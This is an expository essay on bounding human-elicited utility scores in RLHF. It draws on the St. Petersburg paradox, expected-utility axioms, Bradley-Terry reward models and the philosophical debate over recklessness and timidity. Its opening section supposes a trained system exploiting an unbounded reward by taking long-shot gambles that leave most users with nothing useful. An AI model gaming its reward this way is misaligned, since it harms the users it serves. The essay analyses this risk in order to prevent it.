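# Eliciting bounded utility scores from human raters to prevent St. Petersburg-style reward exploitation

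## Utility, reward and the St. Petersburg game

Eliciting utility scores means asking people about possible outcomes and converting their answers into numbers that represent how much they value each one. The scores are bounded if they must all fall between a fixed minimum and maximum. Bounds matter when training an AI system on human judgements, because this training pushes the system towards whatever scores highest on average, and a single enormous score can dominate an average.

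Suppose a system can respond to a request in two ways. It can give a reliably good answer, which scores 1, or it can produce something that has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring ten million and is otherwise worthless, scoring 0. The gamble has an expected score of 10, so a system that maximises expected score takes it, and 999,999 users in a million get nothing useful. If no output can score more than 100, the gamble's expected score is at most 0.0001, so the system gives the good answer instead.

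Eliciting bounded scores to block this sort of gamble is not an established method. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century over whether value has an upper limit. Economists and psychologists have devised procedures for measuring utility, and machine-learning researchers learn scores from human judgements. However, no study appears to follow a score from a person's attitude to gambles to the behaviour of a system trained on that person's answers. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the optimisation methods used in such training to control theory, its notion of reward to the study of animal conditioning, and its notion of measurable preference to philosophy and economics. They warn that assumptions that held in one field can become blind spots in another.

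### The game and its early solutions

The classic example of a tiny chance swamping everything else is the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on flip $n$, the player receives a prize of $2^n$: 2 coins for heads on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third. The expected prize is the sum of each prize times its probability:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac18\cdot 8+\cdots = 1+1+1+\cdots$$

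The prize doubles with each further flip and its probability halves, so each possible prize adds exactly 1 coin to the expected prize, which is infinite. A player who cares only about the expected prize should pay any finite fee for a single game. Yet half of all players leave with 2 coins, and three quarters leave with 4 or fewer.

The problem goes back to a letter that the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli wrote to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. The exchange that followed is available in English as Bernoulli (2013), *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*. Bernoulli's version used a die. In May 1728, Gabriel Cramer of Geneva simplified the game by replacing the die with a coin, with prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and remarked that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

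Cramer explained the paradox by saying that mathematicians value money by its quantity and sensible people by the use they can make of it. He reasoned that having more than $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, coins would give him no more pleasure, so he treated every larger prize as worth only that much. The first 24 terms of the sum then contribute half a coin each, for a total of 12. The remaining terms halve each time and add up to 1, so the game is worth 13 coins.

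He admitted that the ceiling was not quite right, since 100 million coins please a person more than 10 million, though not ten times as much. In a postscript he tried a smoother rule, in which the value of a sum of money is its square root. The game's expected value on this scale is about 1.71, which corresponds to 1.71 squared, or about 2.9 coins. In modern terms, 2.9 coins is the game's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the player values as much as the gamble.

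Nicolas Bernoulli replied that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they treat a very small probability as zero, and that the usefulness of vast sums plays no part. He calculated that someone who ignores every prize above 8 coins would value Cramer's game at 2 coins, but he conceded that nobody can say exactly where a probability becomes small enough to ignore. Cramer answered that he could find his own ceiling just by asking himself how much wealth would be enough, whereas he could never settle at what point a probability becomes zero. This is an early argument for bounding the value of outcomes, and it assumes that a person can report where the bound lies. Whether people can do so is an empirical question, and Cramer offered no evidence beyond his own case.

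Ten years later Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, published in 1738 by the Petersburg academy that gave the game its name, worked out a general theory. The value of an item, he argued, must rest on the utility it yields and not on its price. He imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances. The man would do well to sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Bernoulli then assumed that a small gain yields utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If $x$ is wealth, $y$ utility and $b$ a constant, this means

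$$dy = \frac{b\,dx}{x}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = b\log\frac{x}{a},$$

where $a$ is the person's starting fortune. On this logarithmic scale each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. The St. Petersburg game now has a modest value: a player who would own nothing but the prize should value it at 4 coins.

The square root and the logarithm both rise ever more slowly, but neither has an upper limit. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that the paradox therefore returns if the prizes grow fast enough. For the square root, a prize of $4^n$ coins is enough, because its square root is $2^n$. The logarithm requires much faster growth, such as a prize of $2^{2^n}$ coins, which exceeds four billion by the fifth flip.

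The same construction works for any unbounded utility. For every $n$ there must be some prize with a utility of at least $2^n$, since otherwise $2^n$ would be an upper limit. If the game awards that prize when the first heads comes on flip $n$, every term of the expected utility is again at least 1, so the sum is infinite. No such game exists for a bounded utility, because an average cannot exceed an upper limit on the numbers being averaged.

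Philosophers now usually state the game in units of utility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* does, so that the diminishing utility of money cannot resolve the paradox. In this version, the player always wins a finite amount of utility, which is always less than the game seemed to be worth beforehand.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game is a liar, because no bank is indefinitely large and so nobody could honour the bet. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson answered that a player who gives the offer any chance of being genuine still has an infinite expected payoff. Jeffrey's reply has even less force for a score that a computer program calculates, since no bank has to pay it out.

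### What a ceiling does to the game

Cramer's ceiling is easy to work out in general. Keep the prize at $2^n$ for the first $m$ flips, and pay $2^m$ for any later heads. The first $m$ terms add 1 each. The chance that all of the first $m$ flips come up tails is $1/2^m$, and the player then receives $2^m$, which adds one more unit:

$$m\cdot 1+\frac{1}{2^m}\cdot 2^m = m+1.$$

A ceiling of $2^{20}$, about one million, gives a value of 21. Doubling the ceiling gives 22, and a ceiling of about a billion gives 31.

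The exact height of a ceiling can matter a lot. In the St. Petersburg game, the value grows slowly as the ceiling rises because doubling a prize always halves its probability. In the opening example, the gamble's chance of success stays at one in a million whatever the prize, so if the prize sits at the ceiling, doubling the ceiling doubles the gamble's value. A ceiling of 100 makes this gamble harmless, but a ceiling of ten million, though also finite, leaves it ten times as attractive as the good answer.

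### Expected utility, and what "bounded" means

Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli assumed that a sensible person maximises average utility. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for the assumption by starting from choices. They considered a person's preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with stated outcomes and stated probabilities, and imposed four conditions:

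- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both A and B does not change which of the two the person prefers.

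They proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some function $u$. If a lottery $L$ yields outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, its expected utility is

$$EU(L)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

and the person prefers whichever lottery has more of it. Nobody need calculate $u$ or feel it. Whether conditions of this kind also force $u$ to have an upper limit depends on how wide a range of lotteries they cover.

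A utility number therefore takes its meaning from choices among gambles. Give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. An outcome with a utility of 0.7 is then one that the person would exchange, without gain or loss, for a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. (The standard gamble, a procedure for measuring utility, puts this exchange to people directly.)

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary because preferences do not fix the zero or the unit of utility, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves every choice among lotteries unchanged. The theorem therefore gives no way to compare two people's utilities. If one rater's utilities run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, the wider range does not mean that the second rater cares more, and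 averaging the two requires a further convention.

A utility scale is bounded if its values stay within finite limits, which need not be 0 and 1. A scale from −40 to 900 is bounded, and changing its zero and unit converts it to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing any preferences.

Squeezing an unbounded utility scale into a finite range changes the preferences it represents, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 10. An even chance of 0 or 10 has an expected utility of 5, so it is preferred to a sure 1. Replacing each utility $u$ with $u/(1+u)$, which is always below 1, changes the utilities to 0, 0.5 and about 0.91. The gamble's expected utility is then about 0.45, so the sure outcome, at 0.5, is preferred.

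A limit on reward offers little protection if it is very high. The largest finite value in the standard 32-bit floating-point format is about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so every finite reward stored in it is bounded, but a one-in-a-million gamble can still have a far higher expected reward than an ordinary good outcome. The useful measure is the distance from the worst outcome to the best, divided by the distance from the worst outcome to an ordinary good one. This ratio doesn't depend on the choice of zero or unit. A gamble between the two extremes has a higher expected reward than the ordinary good outcome exactly when the ratio times the probability of the best outcome is greater than 1. For a one-in-a-million gamble, that requires a ratio above a million.

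### From human judgements to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way of training a language model on people's judgements. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human judgements of its answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Finally they let the language model write answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Write $\pi$ for the trained system, understood as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a request $x$, and $r$ for the learned score. Training then seeks the $\pi$ that maximises

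$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the system's distribution over answers has moved from that of its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the developers choose $\beta$ to set how heavily that movement is penalized. The St. Petersburg problem can arise in the first term because it is an expected value. Apart from the penalty, a rare answer with a huge score can count for as much as a common answer with a moderate one.

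In older reinforcement learning, engineers often wrote a reward rule with a known maximum. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 when the room is within two degrees of its target and 0 otherwise. In RLHF, developers replace the written rule with a learned one, and the usual way of learning it sets no maximum.

That usual way is the Bradley-Terry model. A rater sees two answers, $i$ and $j$, and picks one. The model gives each answer a score and takes the probability that the rater picks $i$ to be

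$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If $i$ scores 2 points higher, the rater picks it about 88% of the time, and if it scores 10 points higher, about 99.995%. Developers fit the scores by minimising the negative log-probability of the raters' choices under the model. If every rater prefers one answer to another, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers this quantity a little further, so no finite gap minimises it.

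Like utilities, these scores have no natural zero, so adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. Unlike with utilities, doubling them changes the predicted choices. A difference of 1 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, while a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Differences in Bradley-Terry scores therefore reflect how consistently raters choose one answer over another, whereas differences in utility reflect what risks a person would take to get the better outcome. Comparing two finished answers doesn't show what risks raters would take, but the training objective averages the scores as if it did.

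Lambert and colleagues observe that, in theory, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem justifies representing preferences by a utility function. They doubt that its conditions hold in practice. Raters' preferences drift over a long run of comparisons, the layout of the options affects their choices, and measured preferences need not be transitive. In the RLHF work they cite from 2020 to 2022, reward models matched people's choices in only about 60 to 75% of comparisons. Training maximises the learned score, which is a proxy for people's preferences.

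### Bounded answers, bounded preferences, bounded rewards

"Bounded" can describe the form a rater fills in, the rater's preferences, or the number that reaches the training algorithm, and a bound on one does not imply a bound on the others.

Almost every answer format has a limit. Lambert and colleagues list the common formats as scores from 1 to 5, rankings of several answers, and choices between two. A rater who thinks one answer is a thousand times better than another can still only give it a 5 or click on it, so the form doesn't record any differences the rater sees among the very best answers. Processing the responses may also remove the limit. The Bradley-Terry model takes choices between two options, which are about as restricted as responses can be, and turns them into scores with no maximum.

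Whether a person has bounded preferences depends on how they would choose among gambles. Cramer claimed that his were bounded, since raising a prize beyond 16 million coins would not have made the game more attractive to him. Someone with unbounded preferences would accept a gamble with any fixed chance of success, however small, if the prize were good enough. Both people would give an excellent answer a 5 on a five-point form, so only questions about risk can distinguish them.

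Developers can bound a reward signal without asking the raters anything, either by capping scores at 10 or by passing them through a curve that levels out. This limits how much any single answer can add to the average, but it does not turn the scores into utilities, and the chosen limit may be far from the raters' own. If the limit is too high, training still rewards long shots that the raters would refuse, while a limit that is too low gives good and superb answers the same reward, so training does not favour the superb ones.

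## Why unbounded scales can be exploited, and what a bound costs

Someone whose utility has no upper limit will accept any odds, however long, if the prize is large enough. Most people find this absurd, but their intuition is weak evidence because people are poor judges of very large quantities. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) cites an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would pay to save 2,000. The paper's own objection to unbounded utility is that someone who has it can make a series of choices that each look reasonable but together guarantee a loss.

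### Lin's two tickets

In their example, Lin values money in strict proportion to its amount. She values a gamble with finitely many possible outcomes at its expected payoff. She also prefers any option that is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. Lin holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg game with prizes in dollars. A shortened game that pays nothing if the first $n$ flips all come up tails has an expected payoff of exactly $n$ dollars. Lin's ticket is better than the shortened game, so it is worth more than $n$ dollars to her for every $n$, and she would not sell it for any sum of money.

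Call this ticket A. A stranger in Long Beach has a ticket B for the same game, played with a different coin, and offers B plus 100 dollars in exchange for A. The story then runs as follows:

1. The return trip costs 50 dollars, so after the swap Lin would hold B and be 50 dollars up. The two tickets are otherwise alike, so she prefers this to keeping A, and she sets out.
2. On the stranger's porch she reads on her phone that B's coin landed heads on the fourth flip. Ticket B pays 16 dollars.
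3. The swap would now bring her 116 dollars. Ticket A is still undecided and worth more to her than any sum of money, so she refuses and goes home with A, 50 dollars poorer.

Lin would have refused even if B had paid a billion dollars. Anyone who knew her preferences could have predicted before she left that she would pay for the ride and return with the ticket she already had. She would have been 50 dollars better off staying at home, however the coins landed.

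A more cautious Lin might foresee her refusal and not go. In Russell and Isaacs's variant for this case, the stranger will come to Lin unless she pays 50 dollars to cancel the meeting. If they meet, he will tell her what ticket A has paid and then offer her B in exchange for A plus 100 dollars. Lin knows that she will accept, because A's result will be a finite sum and B will still be undecided. She now prefers A minus 50 dollars to B minus 100 dollars, so she pays to avoid the meeting. She could have kept both ticket A and her money by meeting him and refusing the trade.

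Lin breaks a rule that Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The rule covers any way of dividing the possibilities into a list of separate cases, finite or endless, each with some chance of being true. If one option is at least as good as another in every case, and better in at least one, it is better overall. Lin prefers A in every case when she lists the cases by what B pays, but prefers B in every case when she lists them by what A pays. To follow the rule, she would have to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

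If the list is finite, this becomes the Sure Thing Principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made a foundation of decision theory in 1954. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for the finite rule support the infinite one equally well. People who break either rule can end up following a plan that was certain to do worse than another available plan. They will sometimes pay to avoid learning something, and they will reject advice from a friend who shares their values and knows more than they do. For example, a friend who had seen B's result would tell Lin to keep A whatever the result was, yet at home she wants to trade.

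Some philosophers reply that Lin does nothing irrational. On the "time-slice" view, rationality applies to each choice at the moment it is made, not to how choices at different times fit together. Lin at home and Lin on the porch are then like the two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who each reason correctly but do badly as a pair. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued this way in 2004. Russell and Isaacs answer that, on this view, people who break Savage's finite rule are not irrational either, so the view gives no reason to keep one rule and drop the other. Their answer is strong against anyone who accepts standard decision theory for ordinary gambles, but not against people who already reject the finite rule, and Russell and Isaacs say they are not arguing with those people.

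Lin's certain loss depends on the tickets having infinite expected value. Suppose the prize stops growing after 200 flips, so that a ticket is worth 201 dollars. On the porch, Lin now trades whenever B has paid at least 128 dollars, which happens one time in 64. Otherwise she wastes her fare, but the rare trades are so profitable that she gains about 143 dollars per trip on average. A ceiling of $2^{200}$ dollars, though absurdly high, prevents the certain loss, but it does very little to reduce her preference for long shots.

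### Infinite value without the paradox

Russell and Isaacs deny that utility has to be bounded. They object to gambles that are better than every outcome they can yield, and a person can value something infinitely without creating any such gamble.

They illustrate this with Maggie, who may go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She compares gambles by the chance of the aquarium and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. Relative to staying at home, the aquarium is infinitely better for her than the park, and no real-number utility, bounded or unbounded, can represent her preferences. Yet Maggie never has Lin's problem, because the two numbers that describe each of her gambles, the chance of the aquarium and the chance of the park, cannot exceed 1 and so cannot keep doubling forever.

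The general condition, which Russell and Isaacs call Limitedness, rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from a fixed baseline. If a person's preferences satisfy Limitedness and von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, they can be represented by assigning each prospect a sequence of bounded numbers. The first place where two sequences differ determines which prospect is better, just as the first differing letter determines the order of two words in a dictionary. Some things can be infinitely better than others, and further things infinitely better than those, but there must be a highest level.

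Maggie would give up a certain trip to the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of going to the aquarium. She takes longer shots than almost anyone, yet her preferences are coherent by Russell and Isaacs's standard. The argument from Lin's tickets is therefore not an argument against taking long shots as such. It implies an ordinary bounded utility function only if we also assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, which Maggie violates.

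Russell and Isaacs also have doubts about their own conclusion and admit that they are not sure what to think. They quote a case in which Methuselah says he would give up a sure dollar for any chance of extra years of life, however small, if the number of years were large enough. They find his preferences reasonable, yet these preferences let someone build a St. Petersburg gamble out of years of life and put him in Lin's position. The philosopher Vann McGee pointed out that a bounded scale implies some future date so remote that a person should trade a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs find that preference weird.

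### Contradictions without trades

The conflict also appears in a few lines of algebra. Let $X_0$ be the outcome of getting nothing, and suppose there is an endless series of outcomes $X_1, X_2, X_3,\dots$, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that an even chance of $X_{n+1}$ or nothing is better than $X_n$ for sure. Now take the lottery

$$L=\tfrac12X_0+\tfrac14X_1+\tfrac18X_2+\cdots$$

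and replace each outcome $X_n$ with an even chance of $X_0$ or $X_{n+1}$. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery ought to be better than $L$. However, it still gives nothing half the time, $X_1$ a quarter of the time and $X_2$ an eighth of the time. The new lottery is $L$ itself, which cannot be better than itself. The proof needs no utility numbers and does not assume that the person can compare every pair of lotteries. It assumes that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole.

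A defender of unbounded utility might give up that assumption for lotteries with infinitely many parts. The problem is worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. A lottery could pay 1 unit of utility with probability $\tfrac12$, −3 with probability $\tfrac14$, 9 with probability $\tfrac18$, −27 with probability $\tfrac1{16}$, and so on. If we pair the outcomes in order, the first pair contributes $\tfrac12-\tfrac34=-\tfrac14$ to the expected value and the next contributes $\tfrac98-\tfrac{27}{16}=-\tfrac9{16}$. Every later pair is also negative, so when the lottery is grouped this way, each part is worse than nothing.

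If we set the first outcome aside and pair off the rest, the first outcome contributes $\tfrac12$, the next pair contributes $-\tfrac34+\tfrac98=\tfrac38$, and every later pair is positive, so every part of the same lottery is better than nothing. To avoid the contradiction, one has to say that a lottery can be worse than nothing even though all its parts are better than nothing, or the reverse. Either claim is much harder to accept than Lin's wasted fare.

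Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, reach a similar conflict without assuming that anyone maximises expected utility. They call a person reckless if, for any sure payoff and any chance, however small, the person would give up the sure payoff for that chance of some larger one. One can then build a gamble with ever larger payoffs, each big enough that a reckless person prefers its small chance to having the previous payoff for certain. For that person, the gamble is better than any payoff it can give. To avoid this result, a reckless person who keeps transitivity must reject one of two rules. One is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case. The other is that an option is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other.

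People who want to keep unbounded utility can question whether infinite lotteries are genuine options. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem needs only finite mixtures, while the algebra and Lin's tickets both require infinite ones. But even in ordinary uncertainty, the range of possible outcomes may have no natural upper limit. Someone wondering how many people will ever live cannot name a largest possible number, and leaving out everything above some chosen figure imposes an unstated limit.

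Another reply uses Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Ethan Bolker axiomatized. In this theory, a person ranks propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow", by averaging the values of the ways each could come true, weighted by the person's own probabilities. The person doesn't have to rank every lottery that can be defined mathematically. Utility can then be unbounded, provided that the person's probabilities for extreme outcomes fall fast enough to keep the averages finite. That condition may fail, because a prize of $2^{2^{100}}$ takes only a few symbols to describe, and someone who considers simple hypotheses more probable will not reduce its probability in proportion to its size.

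Another option is to allow acts of infinite value and treat them as special cases, but this requires a way to rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which always pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game. Petrograd is plainly better, yet both games have infinite expected utility. Colyvan compares the games outcome by outcome and averages the differences, which puts Petrograd ahead by exactly 1. This method fails if the prizes include further rounds of the St. Petersburg game, because the calculation can then require subtracting infinity from infinity.

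### When the axioms force a bound

The standard axioms of rational choice force utility to be bounded only if they cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is unclear about this condition when it says that the axioms of Frank Ramsey, of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and of Savage guarantee a bounded utility. Its argument rests on continuity. Suppose A is worth 1 dollar, B is worth 2 dollars and C has infinite utility. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. But a mixture with any chance of C is better than B, and A alone is worse, so no mixture matches B. Hence nothing has infinite utility, and the entry concludes that the utility function is bounded.

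Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, including continuity, do not require utility to have an upper limit. Every utility can be finite without there being a largest one, as with the whole numbers. For example, suppose the outcomes are sums of money without limit, and a person's utility equals the number of dollars. If this person compares only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, every lottery has a finite expected utility and all four conditions hold.

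The conclusion does follow if lotteries can have infinitely many outcomes and the person ranks those by expected utility too, an assumption Kosonen (2022) makes explicit in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. In her derivation, if utility has no limit, there is a St. Petersburg lottery with infinite expected utility. Take two ordinary prospects, B and a worse one, C. Any mixture of C and the St. Petersburg lottery also has infinite expected utility, however small the lottery's share, so every such mixture is better than B. Continuity requires at least one of these mixtures to be worse than B, so unbounded utility violates continuity.

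In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world. His axioms force utility to be bounded if acts can have infinitely many different outcomes, but not if each act can have only finitely many.

A questionnaire contains only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and a rater's choices among them cannot establish that the rater's utility is bounded over outcomes the questionnaire doesn't mention. But a rater who judges a fixed collection of 500 answers must find some answer best and some answer worst, so the utilities of those answers are bounded whatever the rater thinks about risk. For such a collection, only the height of the bound matters.

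### How small a chance is enough

The earlier rule for gambles between the best and worst outcomes extends to gambles that fail less badly. Suppose a gamble gives the top score $M$ with probability $p$ and a fallback score $f$ otherwise. The alternative is a sure score $s$, which lies between $f$ and $M$. The gamble has the higher expected score when $pM+(1-p)f>s$, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{s-f}{M-f}.$$

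The numerator is what the gambler loses if the gamble fails, and the denominator is the distance from the fallback to the top of the scale. The table gives the probability of the top score above which a gamble beats a sure 0.7.

| Fallback $f$ | $M=1$ | $M=10$ | $M=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.699 | 0.0033 | 0.00011 | 0.000001 |

With a fallback of 0.6 and a ceiling of 1, the gamble needs better than a 25% chance of success. If the ceiling rises to 1,000, a chance of about one in 10,000 is enough. A ceiling still allows some unlikely gambles. In the last row, failure lowers the score so little that a chance of about one in 300 justifies the gamble even with a ceiling of 1.

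A ceiling therefore limits how much a person or system will sacrifice for a long shot, but not how often they will take one. On a scale from 0 to 1, a gamble is worthwhile only if the loss $s-f$ is smaller than $p$, so nobody using the scale will give up more than a millionth of its length for a one-in-a-million chance.

A high ceiling can justify gambles that will probably never succeed, even over many repetitions. Suppose each of 1,000 independent decisions offers a sure score of 0.7 or a gamble that yields the ceiling if it succeeds and 0.699 if it fails. Under a ceiling of 1, a 0.004 chance of success is enough to make each gamble acceptable. Compared with taking the sure score, someone who gambles every time can expect to gain 1.2 in total from about four successes and lose about 1 from 996 failures. They will usually see some successes. Under a ceiling of 1,000, a chance of 1.1 in a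 million is enough, and the gambler has a 99.9% chance of having no successes in 1,000 decisions and losing 1 in total.

Beckstead and Thomas give a case in which the ceiling brings $s$ and $f$ close together. Historians in a utopia are almost certain that past generations lived as well as the present one, but they cannot exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the accepted history is true. The other would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the value of the whole world is bounded, the second policy can come out ahead, which it would not do on an unbounded scale. This is because, if the accepted history is true, the world's value is already so close to the ceiling that even a benefit to everyone adds almost nothing, whereas in the unlikely bad history there is still room for improvement.

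### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas argue that this is part of a wider dilemma. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then with one for 100 years that works with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, because it multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by only a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years that had less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working.

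Anyone who evaluates these deals has to accept one of three positions:

- Recklessness: for any sure payoff, however good, and any chance, however tiny, some larger payoff at that chance is better.
- Timidity: at some point a slight fall in the chance of a payoff outweighs any increase in its size, however vast.
- Non-transitivity: one prospect can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

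For a person who maximises expected value, being reckless amounts to having no upper limit on value, and being timid amounts to having one. For example, a timid person might assign $x$ years of happy life a utility of $x/(x+100)$, which rises towards 1 but never reaches it.

| Deal | Years | Chance | Expected years | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 10 | 0.091 |
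| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 100 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 9,960 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.995 | 99,501 | 0.99402 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.994 | 994,015 | 0.99392 |

Expected years rise with every deal, so a person who maximizes them never stops trading. Expected utility peaks at deal 5, so a person with this scale refuses deal 6. The devil could not make deal 6 acceptable by raising the prize, because even the maximum utility of 1 would give it an expected utility of only 0.994015, compared with 0.994016 for deal 5. The scale stops the person from trading all the way to the last ticket, but it also makes them refuse a virtually unlimited extension of life to avoid a loss of one part in a thousand in probability.

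Beckstead and Thomas describe further drawbacks of a bound. In one example, a raffle saves 1,000 lives with probability 0.1, and a timid person might refuse to swap it for a raffle that pays off with probability 0.099, however many lives the second would save. Beckstead and Thomas reach this swap in small steps. After the first step, the raffle saves 10,000 lives with probability 0.099 and 999 lives with the remaining probability of 0.001. Each later step multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller, which reaches zero after 1,000 steps. Every step looks like a clear improvement, because it saves ten times as many lives in the likelier case and only one fewer in the unlikely case. Yet a timid person who refuses the full swap has to reject at least one step.

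If the value of the whole world is bounded, present choices also depend on distant events. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would count for almost nothing if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, because the total would already be close to the ceiling. Such a scale produces extreme caution even at ordinary odds. Suppose a coin toss gives $10^{10}$ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone close to the ceiling would refuse to raise the prize to $10^{80}$ years if doing so added one second to the misery.

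The other two positions also have problems. Recklessness leads to the St. Petersburg-like gambles already described and, on weak assumptions, to preferring any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. If preferences are non-transitive, no single number can rank the options, so a system has no score to maximise. Beckstead and Thomas largely set this position aside.

The objections to timidity are strongest for goods such as lives, where the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. They are much weaker for the quality of a recipe or a piece of code. An answer of that kind can plausibly be about as useful as any answer could be, so capping its score does little harm.

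### Overruling the people concerned, and the floor

Kosonen identifies a problem with a view that ranks outcomes by people's total well-being but converts that total into a bounded utility before averaging across possible outcomes by probability. The utility has to level off as the total grows, and this can lead to choices that are worse for some people and better for nobody.

Her simplest case has one affected person, Alice, who cares only about her expected well-being. The safe option gives her a level of 1. The risky option is equally likely to give her a little more or a little less than 1, and the possible gain is slightly larger than the possible loss. For example, let the risky levels be 1.6 and 0.5, and convert a total $w$ into $w/(1+w)$. The risky option gives Alice an expected well-being of 1.05, so it is better for her. But its converted values are about 0.615 and 0.333, which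 average 0.474, while the safe option converts to 0.5. Under the bounded view, the safe option is therefore better, even though the risky one is better for Alice and no different for anyone else.

The problem remains even if Alice is exactly as risk-averse as the conversion. The bounded view then ranks her options as she does, as long as she is alone. But suppose many other people will have very good lives in the state where her gamble succeeds and neutral lives in the state where it fails. Her gain now adds almost nothing, because the total is already near the ceiling, while her loss counts in full. The bounded view again goes against her preference, because of people her choice does not affect.

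This objection depends on where the bound is applied. If each of 100 people has a utility between 0 and 1 and the system maximises the expected sum, the sum cannot exceed 100, so it needs no further bound. An option that is better for some and worse for none then always has the higher expected sum. Kosonen is criticising a view that has to allow for any number of people, where bounding each person's utility does not bound the total. Developers who add up many people's scores and then apply a bounded function to the total would face the same difficulty even with a fixed number of people.

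A lower bound creates a different problem, indifference to further harm. In another of Kosonen's cases, a coin toss leads to many unhappy lives on heads and one person getting a lollipop on tails. The alternative leads to far more unhappy lives on heads and two lollipops on tails. If the unhappy lives in the first option already use up all but a millionth of the scale below zero, adding more can lower the score by at most that millionth. A second lollipop worth slightly more than that gives the option with more misery the higher expected score.

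The acceptance threshold is very low for a decision-maker near the bottom of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a decision-maker with a sure score of 0.001 will give it up for a gamble between 1 and 0 if the chance of scoring 1 is more than one in a thousand. The decision-maker will therefore risk any outcome scored barely above the minimum at long odds, even if the people affected would consider it far better than the worst outcome. Setting the minimum well below any likely outcome reduces the problem, but it also widens the scale and increases what a small chance of disaster can outweigh.

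### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The rival remedy leaves the size of the prizes alone and treats sufficiently small chances as zero. Nicolas Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, though he admitted that he could not say where the line should fall. The naturalist Buffon later chose one in 10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of 56 disregards his chance of dying within a day. The mathematician Condorcet settled on one in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested one in two quadrillion. The spread alone suggests that the choice of threshold is arbitrary.

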